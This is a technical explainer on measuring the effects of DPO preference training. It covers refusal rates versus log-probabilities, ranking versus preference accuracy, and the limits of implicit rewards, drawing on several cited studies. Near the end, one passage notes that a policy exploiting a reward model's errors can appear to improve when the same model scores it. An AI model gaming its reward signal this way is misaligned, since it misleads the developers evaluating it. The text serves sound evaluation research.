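Suppose a model has only two ways to refuse a request and one way to comply, and the first refusal is the preferred response in a training pair.

| Response | Before | After, case 1 | After, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in the winner's words | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Refusal in other words | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Compliance | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
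| Refusal rate | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The winner's log-probability falls by 2.3 in both cases, but the refusal rate rises in the first and collapses in the second.

Tracking many refusals instead of one doesn't fully solve the problem. The change in the refusal rate is the average ratio of new to old probability, taken over refusals that the reference policy writes:

$$\frac{\pi(R \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(R \mid x)} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}},\; y \in R}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

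Training curves instead show the average *logarithm* of the ratio, which can't exceed the logarithm of the average ratio. In case 1 the ratios are 0.10 and 2.15. Their average is 1.125, which matches the refusal rate's rise from 0.80 to 0.90, but their logarithms average −0.77, so the average log-probability of refusals falls while refusals become more common. With enough refusals sampled from the reference policy, a rise in their average log-probability would show that the refusal rate had gone up, but a fall doesn't show that it has gone down.

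Averaging the probability ratios would give the right answer in principle, but it rarely works for long texts because a single response whose log-probability rose by 20 would count as much as 485 million unchanged ones. It is simpler to sample responses before and after training and classify them, as Razin and colleagues did in their refusal experiment. They could not have concluded that refusals had become rarer from the falling log-probabilities of the preferred responses alone.

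Sampling has limits too. With 400 independent responses and a rate near 50%, the uncertainty is about five percentage points either way. If none of 300 responses is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. The sampling settings matter because developers often sharpen the model's distribution when they generate text. For example, Shi and colleagues generated their test answers at a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely tokens, and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 75% of the probability. Log-probabilities from the unmodified distribution don't describe such output exactly.

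### Does the policy rank the winner above the loser?

A pair can count as correct in training even though the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. This can happen because preference accuracy, which some papers call reward accuracy, compares the two responses' implicit rewards, so it measures change from the reference policy. Ranking accuracy compares the responses' probabilities under the trained policy.

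In the example, training shifted the log-probability gap between the winner and the loser by 40 in the winner's favor. If the reference policy had given the loser a log-probability 50 higher than the winner's, the loser's would still be 10 higher after training, making the loser about 22,000 times as likely as the winner. The loss would still be 0.018, and the pair would still be marked correct.

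*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* turns this into a rule. If the reference policy favours the loser by $c$ in log-probability, the trained policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy ranks a pair correctly only once the loss on that pair falls below 0.47 for a gap of 5, 0.13 for a gap of 20, or 0.007 for a gap of 50. A moderate error in the reference policy is therefore very hard to reverse. A loss curve that averages over pairs with different gaps can't show how many pairs the policy ranks correctly.

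The paper measured ranking accuracy for several preference-trained open models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO. Most scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On AlpacaFarm, Zephyr ranked 42% of pairs correctly and Llama 2 ranked 40%, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

Length probably explains part of this. Preferred responses are often longer than rejected ones, and every extra token lowers a response's total probability. When the paper's comparison used average log-probability per token instead, the two models scored 54% and 53%. This measure is fairer to long responses but harder to interpret, because models don't generate text from length-normalised probabilities.

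Some wrong rankings would remain even under ideal training. If a share $\alpha$ of judges prefers the winner, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With 75% agreement and $\beta = 0.1$, the last factor is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, which adds about 11 to the difference in log-probability. The ideal policy would correct a gap of 5 but not a gap of 20, so a wrong ranking does not prove that training failed on that pair.

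Still, the ideal policies do much better than the real ones. In the paper's calculations from the preferences recorded in AlpacaFarm, the median ideal ranking accuracy over a range of $\beta$ values was 99% for both Zephyr and Llama 2.

The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue preferences and tracked how its rankings of 1,000 training pairs changed. When the validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. Much of the loss reduction came from widening the margins of pairs already in the right order. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the rule linking loss to ranking applies to any model.

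### Implicit rewards as judges of new responses

An implicit reward is a log-ratio, so a developer can compute one for any text, including responses that were not in the training data. High accuracy on new pairs might suggest that the policy has learned what makes a response good and will write good ones itself.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, used Hamiltonian cycles to test whether a model that learns to judge responses also learns to produce them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to its start. Finding one can be very hard, even though checking a proposed route is easy. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs in which the winner was a valid cycle and the loser was not. Its implicit reward was higher for the valid cycle in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit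 reward model, which has a separate output for the score. Yet the trained policy generated no valid cycles, even for graphs in the training set.

Their first theorem explains how this can happen. An implicit reward can score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy finds a valid cycle once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy could rank every pair correctly and still find one only once in about 45 million attempts.

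A second experiment shows that a policy's ability to rank responses can depend on their exact wording. The team wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement. The models' implicit rewards ranked the original responses perfectly on both training and test prompts. On paraphrases of the same responses, their accuracy was about 2%, while explicit reward models scored 100%.

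An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing. It means that training raised the probability of the disagreeing text relative to the agreeing one in nearly all the paraphrased pairs, even though it moved the odds in the intended direction for the wordings in the data. Neither the results on a few paraphrases nor perfect accuracy on the original wordings can show whether the model agreed more or less often overall.

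One possible explanation is the softmax. Raising the probability of the winner's tokens takes probability from other words that could have appeared there, many of them synonyms, and lowering the probability of the loser's tokens gives some to synonyms of those tokens. An explicit reward model instead scores the hidden embedding of the whole response, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings.

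Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for one-token responses with the hidden embeddings frozen. Each training step changes only the preferred and rejected tokens' rows in the final matrix, so the log-probabilities of any two tokens absent from the data rise or fall by the same amount. The implicit rewards of those two tokens therefore stay equal throughout training, and accuracy on such pairs stays at 50%.

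On ordinary preference data the picture is more mixed. The table gives average accuracies for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
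| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards did much worse than explicit ones when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same, but they did better when models trained on general chat had to judge mathematics and code. Reliance on wording therefore explains only part of the difference between the two kinds of reward, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge.

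In an earlier comparison, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), Lin, Seto and colleagues trained Gemma and Mistral models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and found smaller gaps. On test pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of experiments, nearly a tie. On other datasets it was more accurate in over 90%, although the implicit reward's accuracy was only 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. Those datasets covered chat, summaries and answers to questions, not mathematics or code, which may be why the implicit reward showed no advantage on unfamiliar data.

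The errors matter when developers use implicit rewards to label a model's own new responses for another round of DPO. Lin and colleagues tried this with Gemma-2B. After ordinary DPO, its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval was 10.1%. Two more rounds raised the win rate to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward and to 13.9% with labels from an explicit reward.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, report gains of 8.0 and 9.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 with implicit labels alone, using models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Without correction, the winners selected by implicit reward were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers, so the team subtracted a length penalty from the reward. They also mixed in some of the original preference pairs because they considered the implicit reward an imperfect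 stand-in for human judgment. The gains are evidence that implicit rewards carry some usable information about new responses, but a high reward can also reflect length or familiar wording.

### Evidence for each claim

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The policy ranks A above B | Log-probabilities of A and B under the trained policy; held-out pairs if the claim extends beyond the training data | Loss, margin and preference accuracy, which measure change from the reference policy |
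| It produces A more often than before | A's log-probability before and after, if A is one exact text; classified samples before and after, if A is a kind of response | A higher rank for A, or a wider margin |
| It produces good responses more often | Quality judgments of samples from before and after training, on new prompts | The winners' log-probabilities, or high implicit rewards |

The judge in the last row should be independent of the training signal. If the same reward model labels the pairs and scores the final answers, a policy that exploits the reward model's errors will appear to improve. Language model judges have their own biases, and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* notes that they can miss answers that violate the instructions.

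Distance from the reference policy, measured by KL divergence, helps to interpret all three kinds of evidence. A developer can estimate this divergence from the trained policy's own samples, but not from the training pairs. In the 20-and-60 example, the pair's log-ratios are −20 and −60, which average to −40, but KL divergence is never negative.

A large distance from the starting model makes pairwise measurements a less reliable guide to quality, though it isn't bad in itself. The ranking-accuracy study trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO and had GPT-4 judge 500 of its responses at various points. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model's weights were still close to their starting values. Further away, the win rate fell even though ranking accuracy and test loss kept improving. A developer who watched only test loss would have kept training while the responses got worse.

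Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs to track during training: a fall in the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, and a fall in those tokens' total probability. Tracking them takes little compute and requires no judge.

Some recent papers report more than the margin. *Gradient-Gated DPO* gives separate changes in log-probability for winners, losers, unrelated responses and the model's most confident output. After DPO on Pythia-410M, the log-probability of the most confident output had risen by 5.85, while that of the winners had fallen. IPO and the gated loss based on average probability widened the margin by the same amount, so only the separate figures distinguish them.
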